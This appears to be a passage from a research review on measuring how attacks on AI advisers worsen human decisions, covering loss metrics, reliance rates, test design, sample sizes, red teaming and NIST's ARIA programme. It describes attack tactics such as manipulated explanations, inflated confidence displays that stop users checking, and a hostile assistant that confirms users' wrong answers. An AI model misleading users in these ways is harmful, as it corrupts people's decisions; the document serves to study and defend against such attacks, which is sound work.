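An evaluation should measure how much an attack worsens people's final decisions. The model's error rate covers only the first step towards that outcome. Measures of reliance, confidence and detection help explain the outcome, but each can mislead if reported alone.

### The harm an attack adds

Give each final decision a loss, L. It can be 0 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one, or higher for mistakes that do more damage, such as a missed cancer. The main quantity is

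added loss = E[L(d_attacked, y)] − E[L(d_clean, y)]

Here y is the right answer, d_attacked and d_clean are people's final decisions with attacked and clean advice, and E is the average over people and cases. The evaluator should also report E[L(d_alone, y)], the average loss when people decide without the adviser. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2025) similarly compares decisions people make using ordinary AI advice with those made by people alone or by the AI alone.

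Suppose people make 10 wrong decisions per 100 with clean advice and 22 with attacked advice, so the attack adds 12. If they would make 30 without any advice, the attacked adviser still helps them. If they would make 15 without any advice, they would do better to switch the adviser off while the attack lasts.

The added loss is a net figure, so an attack that spoils 12 decisions and accidentally corrects 3 adds only 9 errors. Evaluators can't identify which decisions the attack spoiled, because nobody can decide the same case twice with a fresh mind. They have to compare averages with and without the attack, which gives only the net increase in errors. The attack caused at least that many errors, and possibly more.

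### Two systems whose ranking changes twice

To see where the harm comes from, an evaluator can split it up:

added errors = N · c · f + M · g

N is the number of attacked cases, and c is the share of them in which the attack corrupts the advice. The follow rate, f, is the share of corrupted advice that people follow in cases they would otherwise have got right. M is the number of later, unattacked cases, and g is how much the error rate on them rises because people trust the adviser less.

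Suppose people would decide all of the first 100 cases correctly with clean advice, and would also be right whenever they reject corrupted advice. An attack fools System A in 40 of these cases, and people follow the corrupted advice in 30% of those, making 12 wrong decisions. The attack fools System B in only 20 cases, but people follow the corrupted advice in 80% of those, making 16 wrong decisions. In the next 100 cases, System A's visible failures lead to 5 more wrong decisions, for a total of 17, while System B's lead to none.

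| What the evaluator counts | System A | System B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted answers | 40 | 20 | B |
| Decisions spoiled during the attack | 12 | 16 | A |
| Decisions spoiled, including later cases | 17 | 16 | B |

People reject 28 of System A's corrupted answers and only 4 of System B's, so System A's users have more reason to lose trust in it and could plausibly make more errors later. If they reject 20 more correct recommendations as a result, and would get a quarter of those cases wrong on their own, they make 5 extra errors.

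The final ranking also depends on how many later cases the evaluator counts. At the same rate, System A's users would make 4 extra errors in 80 later cases, and the systems would tie. The evaluator should therefore fix the number of later cases before the test. In a real test, a difference of one decision would be far too small to rank the systems.

The split misses some errors when people sometimes err even without the attack. A doctor may reject a corrupted reading and keep her own wrong diagnosis, which the clean reading would have corrected. Because she didn't follow the corrupted advice, f excludes her error, but the added loss includes it. For attacks on explanations, such as Li and Yin's, the evaluator also has to count a manipulated explanation as corrupted advice, even if the AI's answer is unchanged.

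### Agreement and switching

Many studies report simpler figures. In a review of 22 experiments, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions, 8 measured how often people agreed with the AI, and 8 measured how often they switched their answers. Accuracy is the closest of these to the main quantity, but it shows the effect of an attack only if the evaluator compares decisions made with clean advice to decisions made with attacked advice.

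*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right, so an attack can replace good advice with bad without changing either figure.

Measures with similar names can also be calculated differently. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines the switching rate as the share of all decisions that change after the person receives advice. If a person and an AI disagree in 20 of 100 cases and the person switches in 10, the switch fraction is 50% (10 of 20) but the switching rate is 10% (10 of 100). An attack that raised the number of disagreements to 50 would raise the switching rate to 25% even if the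 person still switched in half of them. An evaluator could mistake this increase for a change in the person's behaviour.

### Separate rates for right and wrong advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turn the four outcomes in their scheme, described earlier, into two rates. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are

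relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

A person who accepts all of the system's advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one who ignores all of it scores the reverse. In the worked example, if people's initial answers were all correct, relative self-reliance would be 70% for System A and 20% for System B.

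Reporting how often people follow right advice separately from how often they override wrong advice can prevent a false conclusion about why people improved. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without (40.0%). The explanations had about the same effect on how often people followed right and wrong advice, so there is no sign that they helped people tell the two apart. If an attack had made most of the advice wrong, a general increase in following advice could have done harm.

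Reliance rates don't show how often people face wrong advice. Suppose an attack raises the number of cases in which someone first answers correctly and then receives wrong advice from 5 to 40. If relative self-reliance, the share of these cases in which people keep their correct answer, stays at 70%, the number of correct answers changed to wrong ones rises from 1.5 to 12. The evaluator therefore has to report the counts as well as the rates.

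The two rates also miss the attacks mentioned earlier that confirm a person's mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that covers all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. A wrong answer that the AI confirms and the person keeps is classed as "detrimental reliance". But this label doesn't show that an attack caused the error, because the AI might have been wrong without the attack too.

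All of these schemes require a first answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people may stick to an answer because they have already given it, and that many real decisions involve no separate first answer. An evaluator can calculate the added loss from final decisions alone.

### When more reliance helps and when it hurts

As the earlier example of three recommendations showed, how accurate people are depends on which advice they follow as well as how much. If they can't tell right advice from wrong at all, more reliance improves their decisions on yes-or-no questions as long as the AI is right more than half the time. With A as the share of advice they follow and p as the AI's accuracy, Schoeffer and colleagues give the expected share of right decisions as

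A · p + (1 − A) · (1 − p)

Schoeffer and colleagues consider only AIs that do better than chance, but an attack can push accuracy below chance. The table extends their formula to an attack that lowers the AI's accuracy from 90% to 30%.

| Advice followed | Right decisions with clean advice | Right decisions with attacked advice | Errors the attack adds per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 46% | 12 |
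| 90% | 82% | 34% | 48 |

A redesign that raised reliance from 60% to 90% would look like a large improvement in an ordinary test but make the attack four times as harmful. It could still be worthwhile, because people would gain 24 right decisions per 100 clean cases and lose 12 per 100 attacked ones, a net gain unless the attacker reached more than two thirds of all cases. To judge the redesign, an evaluator needs the loss with clean advice, the loss with attacked advice and some estimate of how common attacks are.

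### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

People can make bad decisions because they follow the AI too often or too rarely, or because they follow it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these causes by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker, who knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right, given the details of the case, and picks the answer more likely to be right.

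Let R be the ideal decision-maker's average score and B the score of real people. R_m is the best score anyone could get while following the AI as often as real people do when it disagrees with them. R₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following the person's own answer, whichever is better. Then

reliance loss = (R − R_m) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (R_m − B) / (R − R₀)

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, each based on an image, and that 50 of the images are sharp and 50 are blurred. The AI is right on 80% of the sharp images and 40% of the blurred ones. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI only on the sharp images and gets 40 + 30 = 70 cases right, while someone who always follows the AI gets 60 right.

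A real person follows the AI in 70 cases, 35 of each kind, and gets 54 decisions right. The best way to follow it in 70 cases would be to choose all 50 sharp images and 20 blurred ones, which would give 66 right decisions. The person therefore loses 4 correct decisions by following the AI too often and another 12 by following it in the wrong cases. Dividing these losses by 10, the difference between 70 and 60 correct decisions, gives a reliance loss of 0.4 and a discrimination loss of 1.2.

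Separating how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it can change what a designer should fix. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust the AI less would probably have helped little.

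In an experiment on predicting re-arrest, letting people answer before they saw the AI's recommendation brought their overall reliance closer to the ideal. But it did not help them recognise when the AI was likely to be right, and their discrimination loss was slightly higher.

The ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to estimate when every case is different, because a program can fit the recorded answers so closely that it appears to predict which cases the AI will get wrong. This would exaggerate how far people fall short of the ideal. Guo and colleagues used such an upper estimate for their main results, then checked the conclusions by grouping similar cases.

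Neither loss can replace the added loss in a robustness test, because an attack also lowers the ideal score. Suppose an attack makes the AI right in exactly half of the 100 disagreements, and nothing in the images shows which half. Nobody can then expect to get more than 50 right, so a person who gets 50 right has lost nothing compared with the ideal, even though the same person would have got 54 right with clean advice.

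### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also give the AI's advice too much weight when it repeats evidence they already have. Economists call this correlation neglect, and Kong and colleagues at MIT developed a way to measure it in AI-assisted decisions. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who makes a wrong diagnosis and takes the AI's agreement as proof that it is right.

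Suppose cancer and no cancer start out equally likely. A scan favours cancer by 3 to 1, and the patient's history favours no cancer by 4 to 1. Combining them gives odds of cancer of 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. The AI has read the same scan and also reports 3 to 1, which adds no new evidence. A radiologist who treats the report as new evidence multiplies by 3 again, gets 9 to 4, or 69%, and changes her decision.

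Kong and colleagues describe such decisions with three quantities. Overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Awareness, α, runs from 0 for someone who ignores the overlap to 1 for someone who allows for it fully. Trust, β, is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence, as a multiple of the weight they should give it if they have judged the overlap correctly. If ℓ_H and ℓ_A are the person's and the AI's evidence, expressed as the logarithm of the odds, someone who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

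ℓ_H + β · ℓ_A

If the person and the AI are equally capable, each should ideally get a weight of 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the fraction of evidence they share. If they share half the evidence, each gets a weight of two thirds. When one person in a team of two is more capable than the other, the ideal weights differ.

The loss of accuracy compared with the ideal then splits into two parts:

correlation-neglect cost = Acc(1, 1) − Acc(α, 1)

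undertrust cost = Acc(α, 1) − Acc(α, β)

Acc(α, β) is the accuracy of a person with that awareness and trust. Suppose a person is right 76% of the time alone and an AI is right 65% of the time, with 90% overlap. By the model's formulas, someone who fully trusts the AI and ignores the overlap would be right about 75% of the time, one point below the ideal. Giving the AI's evidence only 30% of its weight would bring accuracy back to about 76%, so the undertrust "cost" would be negative. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies numerical estimates in a similar way, and there too correlation neglect does no harm when the evidence doesn't overlap.

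Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, the exam-question experiment described earlier. They used 2,199 answers from 315 people who had first tried each question alone. AI help raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. People gave the AI's evidence only 28.5% of the ideal weight (95% confidence interval 24.6% to 32.2%). The data ruled out complete neglect of the overlap but could not show how well people allowed for it. The overlap was small, at an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama.

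The experiment provides much better evidence that people gave the AI too little weight than that double-counting hurt them. Even the low weight may not mean distrust, because Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right in up to 50 attempts, while people saw only one conversation and could not know that figure. They also kept only conversations in which the AI recommended a definite option, which excluded many of the unclear replies that had misled people in the original experiment.

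A simulated rule supports this caution. When the person and the AI disagreed, the rule selected the answer more likely to be right, based on the person's confidence and the AI's record on that question. It raised accuracy with GPT-4o by 2.6 percentage points but lowered it with Llama by 1.4. Llama's users had presumably learned something from reading its reasoning that wasn't among the rule's inputs.

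Kong and colleagues did not study attacks, and their ideal weights are ideal only if the AI reports its evidence honestly. Under attack it may not, so a person who "undertrusts" the AI may be better protected than one who uses the ideal weights. An attacker who alters the scan itself could also exploit correlation neglect, because the radiologist and the AI would both read the false evidence and she might count it twice.

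### Confidence, abstention and detection

An attack can do harm without changing a decision, for instance by making a doctor so sure of a wrong diagnosis that she doesn't ask a colleague. Kong and colleagues suggest measuring this with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a person gave to the right answer. Someone who is 60% sure of a wrong yes-or-no answer has a loss of 0.9, and someone who is 99% sure has a loss of 4.6. This measure suits tasks where other people act on the stated confidence.

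Ratings of trust in the AI, such as those used to calculate the trust miscalibration gap, can't replace measures of behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice.

An evaluator also has to decide how to score people who decline to answer. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* reports two experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues in which access to wrong AI advice cut the share of questions participants declined, from 36% to 6% in one and from 44% to 3% in the other.

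Suppose an attack turns 30 declined answers into 30 wrong ones and changes nothing else. Accuracy stays the same, because the number of right answers hasn't changed. By the strict definition there are also no attack-induced decision errors, because none of the answers would otherwise have been right. But if the evaluator sets the loss from declining at a fifth of the loss from a wrong answer, the attack adds as much loss as 24 wrong answers (30 × 0.8). The right fraction depends on the situation, since declining does little harm if an expert is available to help, but a lot in an emergency.

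Detection also needs a second figure, the rate of false alarms. Signal detection theory combines the two as

d′ = z(share of attacks flagged) − z(share of clean cases flagged)

where z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. For Reader 2 in the experiment with altered mammograms, who caught more fakes after training but also raised more false alarms, d′ went from 0.41 to 0.36.

Accurately detecting an attack doesn't guarantee a good decision. A person may suspect an attack and still follow the advice because they have no better answer. They may also reject false advice without suspecting an attack.

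### Recovery after an attack

Recovery time is the number of cases it takes, after an attack, for people to follow correct advice as often as a comparison group that was never attacked. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that researchers have seldom studied how reliance develops over time, so there is little evidence of what a normal recovery looks like.

A short recovery can be as harmful as a long one. If people follow correct advice 40 percentage points less often for 5 cases, they reject 2 more correct recommendations on average, the same number as with a 10-point drop lasting 20 cases. The later errors in the worked example already reflect both the size and the length of the drop, so recovery time mainly shows how long an evaluator needs to keep counting errors.

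After an attack, an evaluator should measure whether people resume following the model's correct advice and whether they also resume following its wrong advice, because an attacker can attack again once people regain trust in the model.

### The average and the worst-affected users

Two systems with the same average harm can affect people very differently. In one, an attack might spoil 12% of each person's decisions. In the other, it might spoil 4% of decisions for nine people in ten and 84% for the rest. The average is 12% in both, but a hospital using the second system would have a few doctors whose decisions it could hardly trust during an attack.

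An evaluator can report the average harm among the most affected tenth of users to show whether attacks hurt some people much more than others. With few cases per person, however, users can land in that tenth through bad luck rather than greater vulnerability. If everyone had the same 12% chance of a spoiled decision in each of 10 attacked cases, the unluckiest tenth would still have about 33% of their decisions spoiled. An evaluator can avoid this error by identifying vulnerable people from one set of cases and measuring the harm on another, or by choosing groups in advance, such as beginners and experts.

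The people harmed most may be those affected by the decisions rather than the users. Li and Yin's manipulated explanations made participants' predictions about reoffending less fair to Black defendants, which an average across participants could have hidden. The evaluator should therefore also calculate the added loss separately for each affected group of patients, defendants or customers.

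## How should a robustness test with people be run?

A robustness test should compare people's decisions on the same cases with attacked advice and with normal advice. To explain any difference, the evaluator also needs to know how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well people do with an AI that makes as many errors as the attacked one, but at random. None of the experiments described so far included all of these conditions.

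### The conditions to compare

The basic design compares people alone, the AI alone, people with normal advice and people with attacked advice. People with randomly wrong advice serve as a further control. The table gives invented results for such a test.

| Condition | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72% |
| AI alone, normal | 90% |
| AI alone, attacked | 60% |
| AI alone, with random errors | 60% |
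| People with normal advice | 80% |
| People with randomly wrong advice | 75% |
| People with attacked advice | 70% |

The attack lowers people's accuracy from 80% to 70%, adding 10 errors per 100 decisions. It lowers the AI's own accuracy by 30 points, so a test of the AI alone would have suggested three times as much harm. People are 8 points more accurate with normal advice than with none, so under attack they do 2 points worse than they would without an adviser.

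The random-error control shows how much of the loss comes from the attacker's choices. When the AI is right only 60% of the time, people lose 5 points even if its errors fall at random. They lose another 5 when the attacker chooses the errors. The trivia experiment described earlier had no such control.

The control has to include as many wrong answers as the attack and randomize everything else the attacker chose. If the attack adapts during the session, the evaluator can pair each attacked participant with a control participant who gets the same number of wrong answers at random moments. To isolate the effect of timing, the control should use the attacker's own wrong answers in a shuffled order. If the attack changes only the explanations, the control needs explanations altered at random by a similar amount. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so an evaluator who wants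 to know whether an attack is worse than a merely inaccurate AI should take the control's errors from the AI's real mistakes where possible.

Each participant should be randomly assigned to only one condition, because someone who notices an attack in one condition may stay suspicious in the next. All groups should judge the same cases.

### Making the test resemble the job

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, criticise current AI evaluations for testing single replies, treating all users as the same and measuring the model's output instead of its effect on people. For example, finding manipulative language in a reply doesn't show whether the reply changed anyone's decision. They recommend building tests around users' goals and measuring changes in users' beliefs and behaviour.

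Participants should be people who would do the job, with as much experience of the AI as its real users have. Leaving a group out can hide a serious failure. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen. Their makers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

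Testing people at a realistic error rate is expensive. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a participant who judges 20 cases will see one error on average, and the evaluator needs 5,800 decisions to collect 290 with wrong advice. Raising the error rate saves money but may make people suspicious. A reasonable compromise is to run most of the test at a higher rate and a smaller group at the realistic rate, to see whether people respond to errors the same way at both rates.

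The evaluator should measure how long people spend on a case at work and allow about the same time in the test. Feedback should also come when it would on the job, since immediate feedback helps people notice an attack. The stakes are harder to reproduce. Paying people for right answers helps a little, but they still won't fear a mistake as much as they would if it could harm a patient.

Participants shouldn't know which condition they are in, and neither should the staff who deal with them or score their answers. Asking participants afterwards whether they suspected anything shows how well the blinding worked. The evaluator should fix the right answers, the main measure and the rules for excluding people before the test starts. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) proposed a framework that captures the whole process and the user's experience as well as the final output. In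 a robustness test, a record of what people opened and how long they looked at it can show whether they missed an attack because they never checked or because the evidence didn't help.

### An attacker who learns from people

A fixed set of attacks can make a system look safer than it is. The US standards institute NIST (2026) reports in an update on its AI work that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt. That finding is about models tested without people, but an attacker can adapt to people too, as Li and Yin did with their explanations.

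The test should give the attacker a practice group. The red team, who play the attacker, try their ideas on this group and then commit to one attack, which the evaluator tests on new participants. Using the same people for both stages would exaggerate the attack's strength, because some of what worked on them will have worked by chance. The threat model should specify what the attacker may observe and how many people the attacker may practise on, since a larger practice group usually produces a stronger attack.

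Testers can find capable attackers by holding an open contest. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a US exercise in which organisers enrolled 457 adults online to make three language models misbehave, then chose participants for a second exercise from the 30 highest scorers. However, someone who is good at attacking models may not be good at misleading a doctor.

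### How many people it takes

Suppose the evaluator expects an attack to lower accuracy from 80% to 70%. The number of independent decisions needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the expected fall if it is real (80% power). With accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, n is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

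Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because a careless participant tends to be careless throughout. The usual correction, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to groups of similar prompts, multiplies n by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The evaluator then needs 290 × 2.9 = 841 decisions, or 43 people, in each condition.

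Asking each person for more decisions soon stops helping.

| Decisions per person | People needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | 290 |
| 5 | 82 |
| 20 | 43 |
| 100 | 32 |

The test needs at least 29 people per condition, however many decisions each person makes. The number needed also depends on the correlation between decisions by the same person, which the evaluator should estimate in a pilot. If that correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the test would need 98 people per condition. Decisions about the same case are correlated as well, so the results of a test with hundreds of people and only 20 cases may reflect those cases more than the attack.

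The comparison with random errors needs far more people because the difference is smaller. Distinguishing 75% from 70% takes about 1,250 independent decisions per condition, or 181 people making 20 decisions each. An evaluator who recruits only enough people for the main comparison probably won't be able to tell whether the attacker's choices mattered.

The evaluator needs even more people if attacks are rare. If only one of each person's 20 cases is attacked, each person provides one useful decision, so detecting the same 10-point fall on the attacked cases takes 290 people per condition. Looking only at those cases would also miss later errors caused by lost trust. Averaging over all 20 cases would include those errors, but it would shrink a 10-point fall on one case to half a point, and detecting that would take about 100,000 decisions per condition even if they were all independent.

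A test of 43 people also provides little information about the worst-affected users, since only about four of them would belong to the most vulnerable tenth. To have 43 such users in each condition, the evaluator would have to recruit about 430 people per condition and find some way to identify the most vulnerable before the attack. If nobody in a group of 43 is badly misled, the share of the population who would be could still be as high as 7% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). By the same calculation, which Kaur applies to prompts, lowering that limit to 1% requires about 299 people with no failures, and lowering it to 0.1% requires about 2,995.

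### What a failed attack can prove

These calculations limit the uncertainty about one attack, but not about whether a different attacker would have succeeded. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has carried out one trial, not a hundred. Similarly, testing one red team's attack on 500 participants gives a precise estimate of that attack's effect but samples only one attacker. Several teams working separately would give a better idea of what attackers can do.

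A failed attack is reassuring only if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system. In one of Kaur's examples, a red team succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 10% of the time against safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the team's success rate against safe systems were 85% instead, a failure would lower the odds by only a third. The success rate against unsafe systems is 90% in both examples, so an evaluator also needs the success rate against safe systems to judge how much a failure means.

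Kaur recommends a positive control, a system known to have the weakness being tested for. In a test with people, this could be an adviser that has already misled similar users. If the red team can't mislead people with that adviser either, its failure with the new system is weak evidence that the new system is robust.

Success rates are also easy to compare wrongly. Chouldechova and colleagues liken some published comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Tests with people can make the same mistake. If an attack misleads people in 10% of decisions, independently of one another, then about 88% of people will be misled at least once in 20 decisions. Reporting the 10% figure for one AI adviser and the 88% figure for another would make two equally safe advisers look very different.

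*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no agreement on what red teaming should cover, how to organise it or how to judge the results. Gaikwad adds that a test provides no information about harms its designers left out. In a small experiment, an open model gave no unsafe replies to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 unsafe replies out of 375 when the same requests were made in five other languages. Machine translation and automatic scoring make the exact rate uncertain, but testing only in English would have missed these failures.

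Red teaming is still useful. Kaur argues that when a harm is fairly common, a test of modest size that finds no failures is strong evidence of safety. This evidence applies only to conditions like those in the test, which is another reason to make the test resemble the job.

### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme is one of the few government efforts to test AI applications both with and without users. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing uses prepared prompts to check what an application can do, red teaming has people try to break its rules, and field testing has people use it normally.

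In the pilot described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications planned meals, planned trips or discussed television series without revealing spoilers. According to NIST's instructions to red teamers (2025), these tasks stand in for more serious ones. A spoiler, for example, represents private or dangerous information. Testers filled in questionnaires, and seven annotators assessed 508 conversations.

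In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) combined some of these results into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. They used 196 annotated sessions and the opinions of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

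The scores can't be used to rank the applications, because each application used a different model for a different task and the researchers had not yet calculated the uncertainty. The three levels of testing also used partly different questions. Still, the meal planner looked worst when tested with prepared prompts and much better in ordinary use. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems, that the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real requests. The first explanation has some support, since annotators gave the field-test conversations a risk score of 3.56 and users gave them 2.03. But the model-testing score came from very few conversations, so the difference may also be partly due to chance.

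The pilot did not test what happens to a user when someone else attacks the adviser. Red teamers knew they were attacking the application, and field testers used it without an attack. The pilot measured reliance by asking field testers to rate statements such as "I can rely on the application" and to say how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but it did not record whether they cooked it. To measure errors caused by attacks, ARIA would have to expose field testers to some of the red teamers' successful attacks and record what they decided.

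The programme is still active. In March 2026 NIST said it provides resources for organisations to evaluate their own systems, and the agency lists an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* dated September 18, 2026. Some related results remain unpublished. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise in October 2024 that found 139 new ways to break AI systems.

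### Deceiving participants

Participants who know which advice is false can't be misled by it, so the evaluator has to withhold that information. The consent form can still truthfully say that the AI makes mistakes and that the researchers will explain part of the study's purpose only at the end. Telling participants that someone may have tampered with the advice would be more open, but it would change the result unless real users receive the same warning. An ethics committee should decide whether the deception is necessary and the risks acceptable.

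Ibrahim and colleagues recommend training participants, debriefing them carefully and asking for their feedback. Debriefing is especially important because the attack is meant to make people believe something false. A nurse who accepted a wrong dose in the test might remember it at work. The evaluator should therefore show participants which advice was wrong, give the right answers and check that they have understood, preferably before they leave. Participants should be able to withdraw their data once they know the test's real purpose. Their employers shouldn't see individual results, or participants who fell for the attack may fear for their jobs.

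Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that simulated users could replace participants from groups at particular risk, such as children or people with mental health problems. The doubts about simulated users described earlier also apply to this use, so a reassuring result from a simulation shouldn't count as proof that these groups are safe.

Evaluators should not attack advice about live patients, because the patient would bear the risk without benefiting, and debriefing the doctor would not undo a missed cancer. Having a second doctor catch every error in time would reduce the danger, but it would also change the situation the evaluator wanted to study. Old scans with known diagnoses can answer most of the same questions without putting anyone at risk. However, doctors may be more careful with a real patient than with a recorded case, and no laboratory test fully captures this difference.

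### From simulation to monitored use

Simulation is a good first step because it is cheap and can't hurt anyone. The evaluator can use it to try many attacks, find out which assumptions about people change the results, and choose what to measure in the laboratory. The evaluator shouldn't drop an attack based on simulation alone, since an attack that fails on one simulated user may work on another, or on a person.

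The laboratory test then compares the conditions described above. If the test shows that a certain kind of reply misleads people, evaluators can automatically check later versions of the model for such replies, an approach that Ibrahim and colleagues support. These checks can reduce the number of tests with people but not replace them, because an attacker may find another kind of reply that misleads people.

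Next, staff can judge recorded cases with the adviser at their usual workplace, using an isolated copy of the software so that no false advice reaches a real patient's file. This shows whether interruptions, fatigue and the ordinary screen layout change the laboratory result. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, includes field testing and red teaming among the ways to test AI where people use it.

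If the results are acceptable, the organisation can begin live use with normal advice and close monitoring. It should record the advice and the decisions, and have independent experts review a random sample of cases. The sample should include cases where the person and the AI agreed, because a shared mistake would otherwise go unnoticed. Before starting, the organisation should also decide what error rate would make it switch the adviser off.

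Monitoring can also show that the laboratory result no longer applies. Suppose participants in the laboratory followed 80% of normal advice, but staff who have used the adviser for six months follow 95% of it on similar cases. These staff may also have become more likely to follow attacked advice, so the evaluator should repeat the laboratory test with equally experienced users.

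## Which safeguards for users hold up under attack?

If a test shows that attacks mislead people, designers can make people think first, show how sure the AI is, warn people, add a second adviser or withhold some of the advice. There is some evidence that most of these safeguards help against ordinary errors, but much less evidence about attacks. None of the results below come from people facing an attacker who had adapted to the safeguard.

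### Prompts to think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three of these features with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. The three features made them answer before seeing the AI's advice, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. In other conditions, participants saw the advice and its explanation immediately or had no AI. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. The table gives percentages.

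| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a prompt to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all cases | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64 | 48 |

The prompts more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did far better on those cases. Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the prompts also led people to reject some good advice. Judging from the averages, people given correct advice chose correctly about 72% of the time without a prompt and 67% with one. On these rough figures, prompts improve accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the advice is wrong. An attack could easily push the error rate above that, so prompts may help more under attack than in ordinary use, if the attacker's errors are no more convincing than the planted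 ones.

Results for other prompts are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. People accepted flawed work least often when prompts asked about the plan's assumptions, and most often when prompts asked what would happen if a step changed. Neither rate differed significantly from the rate without prompts, and people considered the what-if prompts more helpful. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, accuracy was lowest with the assumption prompts, so it is unclear whether they help.

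Having users answer before they see the AI's advice offers little protection if the attacker can see their answers. The attacker could then confirm users' mistakes and argue only against correct answers that users seem unsure of. The hostile assistant in *Learning to Lie* did something similar when it repeated the wrong answer of the most credible player. An interface could prevent this by hiding the user's answer from the AI until the AI has committed to its own.

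Prompts also take time. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to a day with 100 cases. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study also rated the system as more complex when it made them think first.

### Confidence figures and lists of possible answers

An AI adviser can express its confidence in each answer so that people know which ones to check. *Is That Clear?* (2026) mentions earlier research in which people relied less on a language model that expressed uncertainty in the first person. But in the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure when the AI was unsure worked no better than showing the explanation alone.

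These displays rely on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Suppose an AI errs in 10 of 100 cases and shows low confidence in 8 of those 10. If people check only the low-confidence answers and catch three quarters of the errors among them, 4 errors remain. If an attacker raises the displayed confidence in those 8 cases, people no longer check them and all 10 errors remain, even though the AI's answers have not changed. Explanations can fail in the same way, since Li and Yin's manipulated explanations still appeared to support the AI's prediction.

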